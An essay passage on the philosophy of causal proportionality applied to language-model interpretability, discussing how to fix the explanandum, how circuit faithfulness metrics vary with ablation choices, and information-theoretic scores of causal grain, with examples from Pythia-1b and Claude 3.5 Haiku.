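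Researchers can calculate the distance between any two activation vectors, but it can be a misleading measure of similarity. Only one of the 256 dimensions of head 7's output has much effect on the verb, so two outputs can be far apart and have the same effect on the verb, or be close together and have opposite effects. Cohesion may help to explain why a good variable is good, but researchers still have to intervene to find out which differences matter.

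Franklin-Hall also mentions John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that we can manipulate in practice. This favours psychology over neuroscience, because we can change a person's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. The proposal does little to narrow the choice of variables in a neural network, where an experimenter can overwrite a single neuron as easily as a whole layer.

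### A function that sends 3 and 22 to 6

In *Against proportionality*, Shapiro and Sober (2012) argue against the idea that a causal statement should contain no more than is necessary to bring about the effect. They imagine a function on which Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. When X is 3, a strictly proportional statement would have to cite "X is 3 or 22" as the cause, since 22 would also have made Y 6. Yet it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

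Woodward agrees and sees that the example also counts against clause (b) of P, which forbids surplus detail. Functions like this are common in neural networks. With GELU, a widely used activation function, inputs of −0.3 and about −1.4 both give a neuron an activation of about −0.11. Merging the two inputs into one state would not improve an explanation of that activation.

P* has no such clause, so a function that assigns two causes the same effect can satisfy it fully. Blanchard is not convinced that the example should also make us give up the preference for red over a complete list of shades. The two cases differ in how much merging simplifies the description. Merging the shades of red replaces a long list with a single state and loses no information about pecking, whereas merging 3 with 22 shortens the function by only one entry and leaves it to distinguish the other values of X.

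### Does the finest description always explain more?

Interventionists judge an explanation partly by how many "what if things had been different?" questions it answers. Weslake and Franklin-Hall object that, by this measure, a complete physical description would always be the best explanation, and coarser ones could at most be more convenient. Weslake argues that if everything is physical, any question about a gas's temperature corresponds to a question about its molecules, which the microscopic theory can answer.

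Woodward replies that P* requires that someone be able to exhibit the explanation. The standard model of particle physics may in principle imply how share prices move, but pointing this out does not explain a share price. At present, we can show what the price depends on only by using economics and finance. Woodward sees no need to show that the economic explanation would be better than a physical one that nobody can construct. He claims only that it would be no worse, provided that the physical details are conditionally irrelevant given the economic variables.

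Gases come close to meeting this condition. Almost every arrangement of the molecules consistent with a gas's temperature, pressure and volume leads to the same large-scale behaviour. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that if small details always mattered, we could not model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. Weslake observes that the microscopic theory implies everything, but this would be true whether or not the small details mattered, so we can't use it to decide whether a few coarse variables are enough.

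Woodward's reply is weaker for a neural network, because researchers cannot set aside the finest description on the grounds that it is unavailable. They can record every activation in Pythia-1b, whereas nobody can record every particle in a stock exchange. The five words "The keys to the cabinet" produce 655,360 neuron activations. Woodward says that a derivation can count as exhibited even if no human could follow it. By that standard, a full record of the computation explains this one prediction of "are". Researchers can also answer further "what if" questions by changing an activation and running the model again.

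However, Woodward also requires that people can read the pattern of dependence off the explanation, and a record of one run shows only one outcome. Mapping how the verb depends on just the 18 neurons in the circuit, with only two settings for each, would take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 runs. Someone would still have to extract a rule from the resulting table.

Conditional irrelevance is a better defence because it doesn't depend on what people can record or calculate. If the head's position along one dimension fixes the verb preference, then the preference would have stayed the same whatever the values on the other 255 dimensions. A short explanation that includes this fact answers every question about how changing those values would have affected the preference, so the full record gains no advantage by answering them one at a time.

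Some questions require more detail. Franklin-Hall distinguishes describing a cause more finely from describing the mechanism between cause and effect. Someone can explain a car's acceleration by the pressing of the pedal, or also describe the engine parts in between. The second explanation answers more questions, such as what would happen if one of those parts failed, and she says that interventionists must always count it as deeper. Similarly, knowing that the subject was plural isn't enough to predict what would happen if someone deleted head 7. Proportionality helps to decide how finely to describe a cause, but it doesn't settle how many steps of the mechanism to include.

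Complete conditional irrelevance is also rare. Woodward allows weaker forms, in which the details matter only in exceptional states, or make no difference within the range of states likely to occur. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows partial irrelevance, where some lower-level details matter and others do not. Woodward says that if neurobiological details still affect behaviour after we fix the psychological variables, an explanation that includes both is better than a purely psychological one. The same would hold if a few neurons affected the verb in ways that the coarse variable missed.

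### Backup causes and irrelevant companions

Suzy's rock shatters a window, but Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't thrown hers. The window would have broken either way, so its breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's throw in the way List and Menzies's conditions require. The usual remedy is to hold fixed that Billy didn't throw and ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown either. Cases in which both causes operate at once need a different assumption. In Blanchard's example, a measure needs one vote and receives two. Most interventionist theories count each vote as a cause because it would have made the difference if the other voter had voted no.

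Researchers can create these imagined situations in a network. To test head 7 without its backup, they can set the layer 15 head to a neutral value and then patch head 7. This shows what head 7 contributes when the layer 15 head is disabled. The undisturbed model might still choose the right verb without head 7, so researchers need to report the results of patching head 7 both with and without its backup.

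*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes a related problem in which part of a cause would have been enough. A sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, but half of the sledgehammer would have flattened it too. Similarly, in Pythia-1b, patching head 7 alone reverses the average preference between the verbs, and patching the 18 neurons as well makes the reversal stronger. The head is therefore enough, on average, to explain which verb the model prefers, and the neurons are surplus unless we also want to explain how strongly the model prefers it.

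Irrelevant facts can also accompany the real cause. Suppose black holes exist in every relevant situation. Then "the target was red and black holes exist" is true exactly when "the target was red" is true, so both correlate equally well with pecking. A coin's size and shape determine the sound it makes when it lands, but its value also correlates with the sound because coins of different values have different sizes.

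Interventions can remove many of these companions. If a government changed the coin's value without altering the metal, the sound would stay the same. Black holes are harder to remove, but Woodward's rule against lumping separate variables applies here too. The existence of black holes, on its own, makes no difference to the peck. In experiments on language models, companions often come from the choice of sentences. If every plural subject in a test set ended in "s", researchers could not tell whether a component detected plurals or final letters. They would need words such as "children" and "glass" to separate the two.

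Background conditions are another problem. A red target won't make Sophie peck if she is wearing a blindfold, so "a red target and no blindfold" seems a more adequate cause than "a red target". Vaassen adds that, in principle, a red object could eject a particle with enough energy to kill her before she pecked. If we count every physically possible state, almost no ordinary cause is enough for its effect. In practice, we can address this by specifying which states we are considering. For a network, these could be the activations that ordinary text produces, since an arbitrary vector might disrupt the model in ways that no sentence would.

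### Keeping half of the principle

Vaassen thinks that artificial disjunctions and conjunctions are a problem for both supporters and opponents of proportionality, and that some account of naturalness will probably solve it. He gives up half of Yablo's requirement because of a different kind of case. Dougie wears his hat every weekday. It seems true that he put it on because the calendar showed Friday, and also true that he put it on because the calendar showed a weekday. The second cause screens off the first, since he would have worn the hat on any other weekday, but this doesn't make the first claim false.

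Now suppose he wears boots only on Fridays. "He wore boots because it was a weekday" does seem false, because its being a weekday is not enough to make him wear them. Vaassen therefore drops the requirement that a cause include no unnecessary detail. Under his half-principle, P causes E only if P screens off every more specific candidate from E.

This half also has apparent exceptions. Suzy's throw broke the window, although the window would not have broken if she had thrown a marshmallow. Vaassen replies that "Suzy's throw" refers here to her throwing a rock. Speakers often use a general phrase for a specific event, so a true causal claim need not state everything that makes the cause sufficient.

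He also argues that the half he keeps fits our reasons for caring about causes, which include relying on them in new circumstances. Scarlet targets make Sophie peck in many situations, but coloured targets do so only when the colour is red. The principle also makes claims about high-level causes testable. To show that a desire for water caused someone to reach for a glass, we would have to show that they would still have reached for it if the desire had come with somewhat different brain activity.

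The half-principle alone, though, isn't enough to choose a grain for a neural network. It rules out descriptions that are too coarse, but it never rules out a complete list of activations. That is acceptable if we only want to know which causal claims are true. To choose between true claims, we also need to consider which possibilities they cover and whether a shorter description would account for the effect equally well.

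### The working version

The following version keeps the demand that a cause be enough, limits exhaustivity in the way Blanchard proposes and treats surplus detail as a cost. It applies to a specified explanandum and a specified range of inputs and interventions. Within that range, a description of a cause is proportionate to the extent that:

1. interventions on the variable it cites change the effect;
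2. once that variable has a fixed value, changes in finer detail make little or no difference to the effect;
3. it covers the alternative values of that variable and states which outcomes go with them; and
4. it combines separate quantities only if they affect the outcome through a common route.

A description that meets these conditions poorly may still identify a real cause, but it explains the effect less well. If a coarse and a fine description meet them equally well, either is acceptable, and the coarse one has the advantage of being shorter.

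In Pythia-1b, the exact outputs of head 7 for one matched pair of sentences meet the first two conditions but not the third, because they cover only that pair. The head's position along one dimension meets the first condition, nearly meets the second on the sentences tested, and can meet the third once someone states which positions favour which verb.

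## Fixing what is to be explained

Suppose Sophie pecks at every red target but pecks harder at scarlet ones. "Because it was red" better explains why she pecked, while "because it was scarlet" better explains why she pecked so hard. Woodward applies P* only to an effect specified in advance, because a cause may satisfy it well for one effect and poorly for another. The specified effect and the facts about the system together determine how much variation an explanation has to account for.

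The question "Why did the language model write 'are'?" doesn't specify whether to explain one output or many, which property of the output to explain, what to contrast it with, or which inputs to consider.

### What "Why did it write 'are'?" leaves open

An explanation of a pattern, unlike an explanation of a single output, has to hold across inputs, and the model may not process them all in the same way. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which were built from several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between them. A component may therefore explain the verb in one template and be irrelevant in another, even though "the subject was plural"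 is a good explanation in both.

Two circuits can overlap little even when the model does the task in one way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands shared about 37% of their combined connections. Yet the connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on that band. The two groups in GPT-2 overlapped far less, which makes separate mechanisms more plausible there, but running each circuit on the other's inputs is the stronger test.

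The next choice is which property of the output to explain. The gap between two tokens' scores, called logits, fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

log(P(are) / P(is)) = s(are) − s(is)

where s is the score. Suppose "are" has a probability of 30% and "is" a probability of 1%. A component that adds 1 to both scores raises "are" to about 53%, but "are" is still 30 times as probable as "is". That component helps to explain why "are" was so probable and makes no difference to the gap between the two verbs.

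| What someone wants to explain | Changes that make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| "Are" has the highest score | Any change that leaves "are" on top |
| The gap between "are" and "is" | Any change that moves both scores equally |
| The probability of every token | None that alters any probability |

The more changes in output the explanandum leaves out, the coarser its proportionate cause can be. Researchers who want to explain the model's whole output distribution often use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. KL divergence detects a shift in probability from "were" to "have", while the difference between the scores for "are" and "is" does not.

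What needs explaining also depends on the contrast. The subject's number explains why the model produces "are" rather than "is", but explaining why it produces "are" rather than "that" requires identifying what makes it produce a verb at that point. In a patching experiment, the choice of the second prompt sets the contrast. Both "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" call for a verb next, so swapping activations between them cannot show why the model produced a verb at all.

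Finally, what is to be explained depends on the range of inputs. The pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) raises this issue in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, in response to recent claims that single neurons are easy to interpret. Part of the evidence for those claims is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That figure is an average over some collection of text, so the error could still change much more on rare inputs. The post reports no experiments, but it suggests sensible additions to the test set, such as nonsense text, patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training).

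### The two halves of 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the answer through the model's learned features and found two parallel pathways.

On the rough-size pathway, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". On the last-digit pathway, features for the final digits feed one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the two pathways together determine the answer.

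The rough estimate is therefore the proportionate cause of the answer being in the nineties, and the final digits are the proportionate cause of its ending in 5. Each would be surplus detail in an explanation of the other fact, but explaining why the answer is 95 requires both.

Companion experiments support this division. When researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the rough-size features of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. The results do not fit perfectly, because suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

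"In the nineties" also does not quite fit the rough-size pathway, since an estimate near 92 does not rule out 88 or 89. The estimate explains why the answer was in the nineties rather than the fifties, but explaining why it was not in the eighties also requires the final 5, which leaves 85 as the nearest alternative.

The answer also depends on the range of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responds to. A thousand of these sums end in 5, but only 200 of them add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The others have final digits of 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 7 and 8. Across all 10,000 prompts, "the final digits were 6 and 9" is like "scarlet", and "the sum ends in 5" is like "red".

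The same 6-and-9 feature is active in some text with no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A full answer to "Why does it end in 5?" must here also explain what led the model to add a volume number to a date, a question they leave for future work. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model activates features for 4 + 5 that would normally promote the answer "9", but it also uses their result in a further step to give 27. An explanation that works for bare sums can therefore fail when the range of inputs includes longer expressions.

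Researchers have described addition in other models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes separate sums on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If that is right, the answer is odd because of the sum on the circle of period 2, which is a narrower cause than the cause of its ending in 5. However, Goodfire's causal test changed all the circles together, so it supports the account of the whole sum better than it supports a separate role for any one circle.

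### How the scoring method changes the question

Researchers can also fix what is to be explained without meaning to, by how they score a circuit. A faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate the rest of the model, replacing its activations to remove their contribution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in designing such a test, besides the output measure. These include whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what values to substitute, and at which positions in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

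They then rescored a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. Ablating connections instead of components raised this figure substantially, to a median well over 100% when the test used the positions that the circuit specifies. Ablating at every position lowered the figure, as did substituting activations from another sentence instead of averages, although this second difference was not statistically significant when connections were ablated.

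The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 and 0.4. The circuit recovers 59% of the average gap, but the average of the two percentages is 225%. Some real prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues attribute such extremes mostly to how the score is defined. It divides by the size of the full model's behaviour, so it becomes unstable when that behaviour is slight. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), two circuits scored 3.48 and 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. A faithfulness score is therefore not the share of a behaviour that a circuit explains.

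The score also depends on a contrast set by the scale's zero point. Yao and colleagues' sufficiency score of 83% for the 18 neurons and the head in Pythia-1b is measured from a full preference for the opposite verb. If the scale starts at no preference between the verbs, as it does for Miller and colleagues, the same result is 2.29 out of 3.48, or 66%. Arora and colleagues start from the preference that remains after ablating the entire model, which would generally give a different figure from either of these.

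The values substituted for a component's activations determine what the experiment takes as given. Setting activations to zero removes everything the component contributes, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Substituting averages, or activations from a similar sentence, preserves whatever stays constant across the test sentences. Miller and colleagues conclude that zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. Those who take that as given and want to know why the name was "Mary" are better served by average values.

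Miller and colleagues show the consequence in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Patching from another input therefore leaves that information intact, while zeroing the connection destroys information the program needs. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched for the circuit by patching, so their three search algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues also used patching to define the correct circuit, and had all three algorithms test individual connections, each algorithm recovered the circuit perfectly.

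Makou and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in larger models. They started with the connections common to all their word-copying circuits, added those found for only one frequency band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band. An accuracy of 1 means copying every word correctly.

| Value substituted outside the circuit | Gain, Pythia-160m | Gain, Pythia-1b | Gain, Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|---|
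| Activation from another input | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.756 |
| Average activation | 0.401 | 0.427 | 0.141 |
| Zero | 0.127 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

Counting all of each component's outgoing connections, instead of only those the search had selected, also raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found by patching for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third under average ablation.

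Some of these discrepancies arise because the methods measure different things, but others may reflect damage to the network. Zeroing most of a network can put it in a state that no text would produce, and the larger Pythia models almost stopped copying under that treatment, which left little accuracy to compare. Results that hold across methods are more reassuring. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of attention heads made it return to ordinary addition on every test problem, whether the ablation used zeros, averages or values specific to each problem.

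### Do interests make the choice of grain subjective?

Woodward accepts that P* involves "a kind of interest or goal relativity" and thinks any theory of explanation will have some. On his account, the right grain is still not a matter of taste, because people's interests determine only which effect they want explained. The proportionate description then depends on how that effect depends on its possible causes. If someone asks why Claude's answer ended in 5, the rough estimate is not the right cause, however much they care about it, because changing the estimate does not affect the pathway for the last digit.

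Woodward makes a similar argument about mathematical proof. Our ability to follow proofs may influence which ones we write down, but whether someone has produced a valid proof is still an objective matter.

Researchers may also choose a question to suit the units they already prefer, which is more troublesome. Explaining the probability of "are" to six decimal places would involve a great many neurons, whereas explaining only why the output was an English word would involve hardly any detail about the grammatical subject. Both explanations can be correct without conflicting, but neither helps someone who wants to correct agreement errors. Researchers' interests also affect which inputs they include and how much change they count as "little or no difference" in the working version of proportionality. Making these choices after seeing the results can make almost any unit look proportionate.

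*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, recommends choosing units according to the goals of a study. It seems safer to let the goals determine what is to be explained, and then let experiments determine the unit. Otherwise a researcher's preference for neurons or features can look like a finding about the model.

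### Writing the question down before choosing units

A researcher can guard against this by recording a few decisions before looking inside the network:

1. Name the model and the output, and say whether the question concerns one output or a pattern.
2. Complete the phrase "rather than …".
3. Choose the measure, its zero point and the method of averaging.
4. List the inputs, including some that might break the expected explanation.
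5. State what to take as given, and choose substitute activations that preserve it.
6. Decide how large a change in the measure counts as a difference.

For the agreement example, the question might be "Given that a present-tense verb comes next, why does the fully trained Pythia-1b give the verb that matches the subject a higher score than the one that does not, across these 192 sentence pairs?" This wording does not mention neurons, heads or features, so it does not favour any of them. It also takes the present-tense verb as given, so an explanation of why a verb comes next would answer a different question.

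The question "Why does the model refuse?" leaves most of what is to be explained unspecified. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, its reply is an apology and a statement that it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and the researchers suggest that features for people familiar to the model suppress it. When the same question is given as plain text to continue, outside the conversation format, the model produces the guess "pickleball". The word "refuse" may also refer to turning down a harmful request. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a concept of toxicity or something more superficial, such as the mention of a demographic group, produces such refusals.

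| A more definite question | Candidate for a proportionate cause |
|---|---|
| Why did the reply begin with an apology rather than a sport? | The "can't answer" features outweighed those that promote sports |
| Why did it apologise about Batkin rather than answer, as it would about a famous athlete? | The model did not recognise the name |
| Why did it apologise in conversation rather than guess, as it did in plain text? | The conversational format activated the "can't answer" features |
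| Why does it turn down harmful requests rather than harmless ones? | Either a concept of harm or a superficial sign of it |

If the question is vague, someone who favours learned features can point to the top row, and someone who favours a variable such as "name recognised or not" can point to the row below. A researcher who studies neurons or attention heads could probably find some that raise the probability of an apology. Each would have identified a real cause of some refusal. To answer the question in the bottom row at any grain, researchers still need to test harmful requests that mention no demographic group and harmless requests that do.

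## Scoring how well a cause fits

Once we have fixed what we want to explain, we can compare candidate causes. Several philosophers have tried to score them using information theory. They measure how much we learn about the effect by knowing the cause, and how much of the detail in the cause makes no difference to the effect.

### Entropy and mutual information under interventions

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a variable's value, in bits:

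H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values y. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A variable with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the value. The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y.

Ordinary mutual information does not distinguish causes from correlates, so a barometer would score well as a "cause" of storms. Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, therefore calculate it for interventions:

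I(X̂; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

The hat means that an experimenter sets X from outside, and H(Y | X̂) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains afterwards. Griffiths and colleagues use this quantity to measure causal specificity, which is roughly how finely one can control an effect through its cause. They also show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability for each value of the cause.

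This number doesn't penalise surplus detail. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of Information as a Measure of One-to-One Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure that does. It adds H(Y | X̂) to H(X̂ | Y), the uncertainty about the cause that remains once we know the effect. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, point out that these two terms correspond to the two clauses of Woodward's original condition P. The first is large when the cause leaves the effect open, and the second is large when differences in the cause make no difference to the effect. They rescale the sum and subtract it from 1, which gives

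PROP = I(X̂; Y) / H(X̂, Y)

where H(X̂, Y) is the entropy of the cause and effect taken together. PROP is 1 when each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and 0 when the cause tells us nothing.

### Eight shades, four of them red

Suppose an experimenter shows Sophie eight shades equally often. Four are shades of red, and she pecks only at those. Whether she pecks has an entropy of 1 bit.

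| Cause variable | Information about pecking (bits) | Entropy of the cause (bits) | Information ÷ entropy of the cause | PROP | Information ÷ entropy of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight shades | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Red or not red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The figure of 0.14 is low because knowing that a shade is not scarlet is little help in predicting whether Sophie will peck. She pecks at three of the seven other shades, which leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty on seven trials out of eight.

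Dividing the information by the entropy of the cause gives the share of the cause's detail that matters to the effect, which is a simple illustration of proportionality. Gebharter and Eronen call this ratio the specificity of the effect and do not use it as their measure of proportionality. It can be 1 even when the cause leaves much of the effect unexplained. Suppose Sophie pecks either hard or softly at red and turns either left or right at any other colour, with equal probability in each case. If the experimenter shows red half the time, the ratio is 1 because all the detail in {red, not red} matters. But PROP is only 0.5, because the colour leaves half of the uncertainty about her response.

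The last column gives what Gebharter and Eronen call the specificity of the cause, and red scores the same as the full list of shades. Woodward's revised condition P* also treats them as equal. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that Woodward gave up proportionality when he replaced P with P*, and kept only this kind of specificity.

### Which values, and how often

A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan, each set half the time, scores 1 in all three ratio columns. Franklin-Hall's objection to P therefore applies to these measures too. They are calculated from a given list of values, so a restriction on which values a variable may leave out has to come from elsewhere.

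The scores also depend on how often the experimenter sets each value, even when Sophie's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the experimenter shows scarlet on 40% of trials, the other three reds on 10% between them, and the four remaining colours on 12.5% each. PROP for {scarlet, not scarlet} rises from 0.10 to 0.45, above the full list of shades at 0.40. If the experimenter never shows the other reds, that score rises to 1, as it does for crimson in Jäger's box.

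### The limits of higher-level causes

Gebharter and Eronen use these measures to ask whether a higher-level cause, such as a mental state, can score higher than the lower-level state that realises it. It can on PROP, but whether it does in a given case is an empirical question, and they doubt that this is as common as List and Menzies suggest. A higher-level cause is certain to score at least as high if all its realisations have the same effect, but small differences between them can easily violate this condition. For example, one realisation of a mental state might produce an action with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.69.

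The result for the specificity of the cause is less favourable to higher levels. The lower-level state fixes the higher-level one, so the higher-level variable adds no information about the effect beyond what the lower-level variable provides. In one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, four equally frequent low-level states produce an effect with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%. A coarse variable merges the first two states and the last two. It has a higher PROP than the four-valued variable (0.085 against 0.069) but removes less of the uncertainty about the effect (16% against 20%).

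If the best explanation is the one that answers the most questions about what would have happened otherwise, a higher-level explanation can therefore be no better than a lower-level one. Gebharter and Eronen set aside practical advantages, such as being easier to compute or to generalise. Their result still allows a preference for coarse descriptions of a network, but that preference has to be justified by the drawbacks of surplus detail.

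The theory of causal emergence, from Erik Hoel and colleagues, is consistent with this limit, although it allows a coarse description to have more effective information than a fine one. Effective information is mutual information when an experimenter sets every state of the cause equally often. Suppose only two of the eight shades were red. Showing all eight equally often would give 0.81 bits about pecking, while showing red half the time would give 1 bit. The gain comes from showing red more often, whereas Gebharter and Eronen use the same frequencies at both levels. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the related criticism that choosing the coarse description with the most effective information lets distortions in the description obscure the system itself. Hoel's later theory, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), can find an advantage for the coarse description without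 equal frequencies.

### Can a description that loses information be better?

Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboro cigarettes a day for ten years causes lung cancer slightly more often than smoking 20 of another brand. A variable that records the brand then gives more information about cancer than one that records only whether someone smokes. But Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that someone who wants to avoid cancer may reasonably ignore the brand, because the advice is not to smoke either one. They call this lossy compression, meaning that a simpler description leaves out some real dependence. In their view, people who followed Woodward's principle would avoid such compression. Yet people often compress in this way, and Woodward thinks that how people actually reason about causes is a good guide to how they ought to.

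Kinney proposes measuring the loss by its effect on decisions, using how much someone would pay to learn the value of the cause before they act. If they would pay no more to learn which brand a person smokes than to learn whether the person smokes, they lose nothing of value by using the coarser variable.

Woodward replies that he had in mind cases like the gas, where temperature and pressure can stand in for the molecules with almost no loss. He accepts that people also trade proportionality off against other goals. Some of these are widely shared, such as having a generalisation that applies in many situations, while others reflect an individual's limited time or memory. He doubts that there is a single correct weighting of these goals, and he thinks that saying people maximise some utility function doesn't explain much.

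Kinney and Lombrozo have also tested how people judge such descriptions. For *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, they gave 450 adults descriptions of invented causal systems. In one, a mushroom often grows bumpy stems in high-mineral soil, and sodium in the soil may make this more likely. When sodium made little or no difference, participants rated the claim that left it out about as highly as the more detailed claims. In six studies with 2,364 participants, reported in *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, people tolerated losing more information when it was irrelevant to a decision they had to make. These results support the claim that people accept some loss of information, but they can't show how much a good explanation may lose.

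The exchange rate can also be written into the measure. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, look for a coarse variable T that makes

I(X; T) − β I(Y; T̂)

as small as possible. The first term is the detail that T keeps about the fine-grained cause X, and the second is the information that setting T gives about the effect, multiplied by a chosen weight β. For the eight shades, {red, not red} is the best choice whenever β is above 1. Below 1, the formula favours a variable with only one value, which says nothing. When a coarser variable loses information, β determines how much loss is acceptable, and the formula provides no reason for choosing one value of β over another.

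### Determinate intervention effects

Another approach, from *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, avoids frequencies. An intervention has a determinate effect if every fine-grained way of carrying it out gives the effect the same probability. "Make the target red" leaves the shade open, but it has a determinate effect because Sophie pecks at every shade of red. "Make the target not scarlet" does not, because she pecks at some non-scarlet colors and not at others. The proportional cause variable is the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects.

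To find it, a researcher puts two fine-grained states x₁ and x₂ in the same group exactly when

p(y | do(x₁)) = p(y | do(x₂)) for every value y of the effect.

For Sophie, this gives {red, not red}, which the definition also ranks above {scarlet, cyan}. Both variables have determinate effects, but {red, not red} is coarser because scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of not-red. This is a stricter form of Blanchard's point that red is more informative, because the claim about red entails the claim about scarlet and cyan. However, the grouping rule merges 3 and 22 in Shapiro and Sober's function because it groups states only by their effects.

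The definition allows no loss of information. In Gebharter and Eronen's example, it requires merging the two states that both give 20% and keeping the states that give 50% and 80% apart. The resulting three-valued variable has a PROP of 0.084, just below the 0.085 for the variable that merges the 50% and 80% states. PROP can therefore be higher for a description that loses information than for one that loses none.

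An exact rule is too strict for most questions about networks. Hardly any two activation vectors will give "are" exactly the same probability, so grouping the vectors by that probability would put almost every one in its own group. Grouping them by which verb scores higher could produce just two large groups. For an effect between these extremes, a researcher has to state how much variation within a group is acceptable, which again requires choosing a tolerable loss.

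### What a score for a network requires

To compute any of the information scores for a network, researchers must choose an input distribution, an intervention distribution and a way of binning activations (sorting continuous numbers into a limited set of values).

The input distribution affects how much there is to explain. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), the networks had only 4,096 possible inputs, and the calculation treated them as equally likely. Language models have no comparable list of inputs. If the verb always agrees with its subject, its number (singular or plural) has 1 bit of entropy when half the test sentences have plural subjects, but 0.47 bits when a tenth do.

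The intervention distribution specifies how often the experimenter sets each internal state. Simoes and colleagues point out that an experimenter intervening on a coarse variable must also choose how often to use each fine-grained state that realises it. To set head 7 of Pythia-1b to "plural", an experimenter could use the head's stored outputs from plural sentences or arbitrary vectors on the plural side of the relevant dimension. The arbitrary vectors would include states that no sentence produces.

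Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, applied random noise independently to every neuron in a layer. Ten million samples were enough for reliable scores, but their layers had at most 25 neurons, whereas each MLP layer of Pythia-1b has thousands. To reduce the computation, they shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and left out half of the digits.

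Binning is necessary because exact activations nearly always differ between inputs. Without binning, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) explains, a layer's measured entropy depends only on the number of inputs. If head 7 produced a different output for each of the 384 sentences in the Pythia-1b experiment, its entropy would be log₂ 384, or 8.6 bits. Even if these outputs determined the verb, PROP would be only 0.12, and doubling the number of sentences would lower it to 0.10 without any change in the network.

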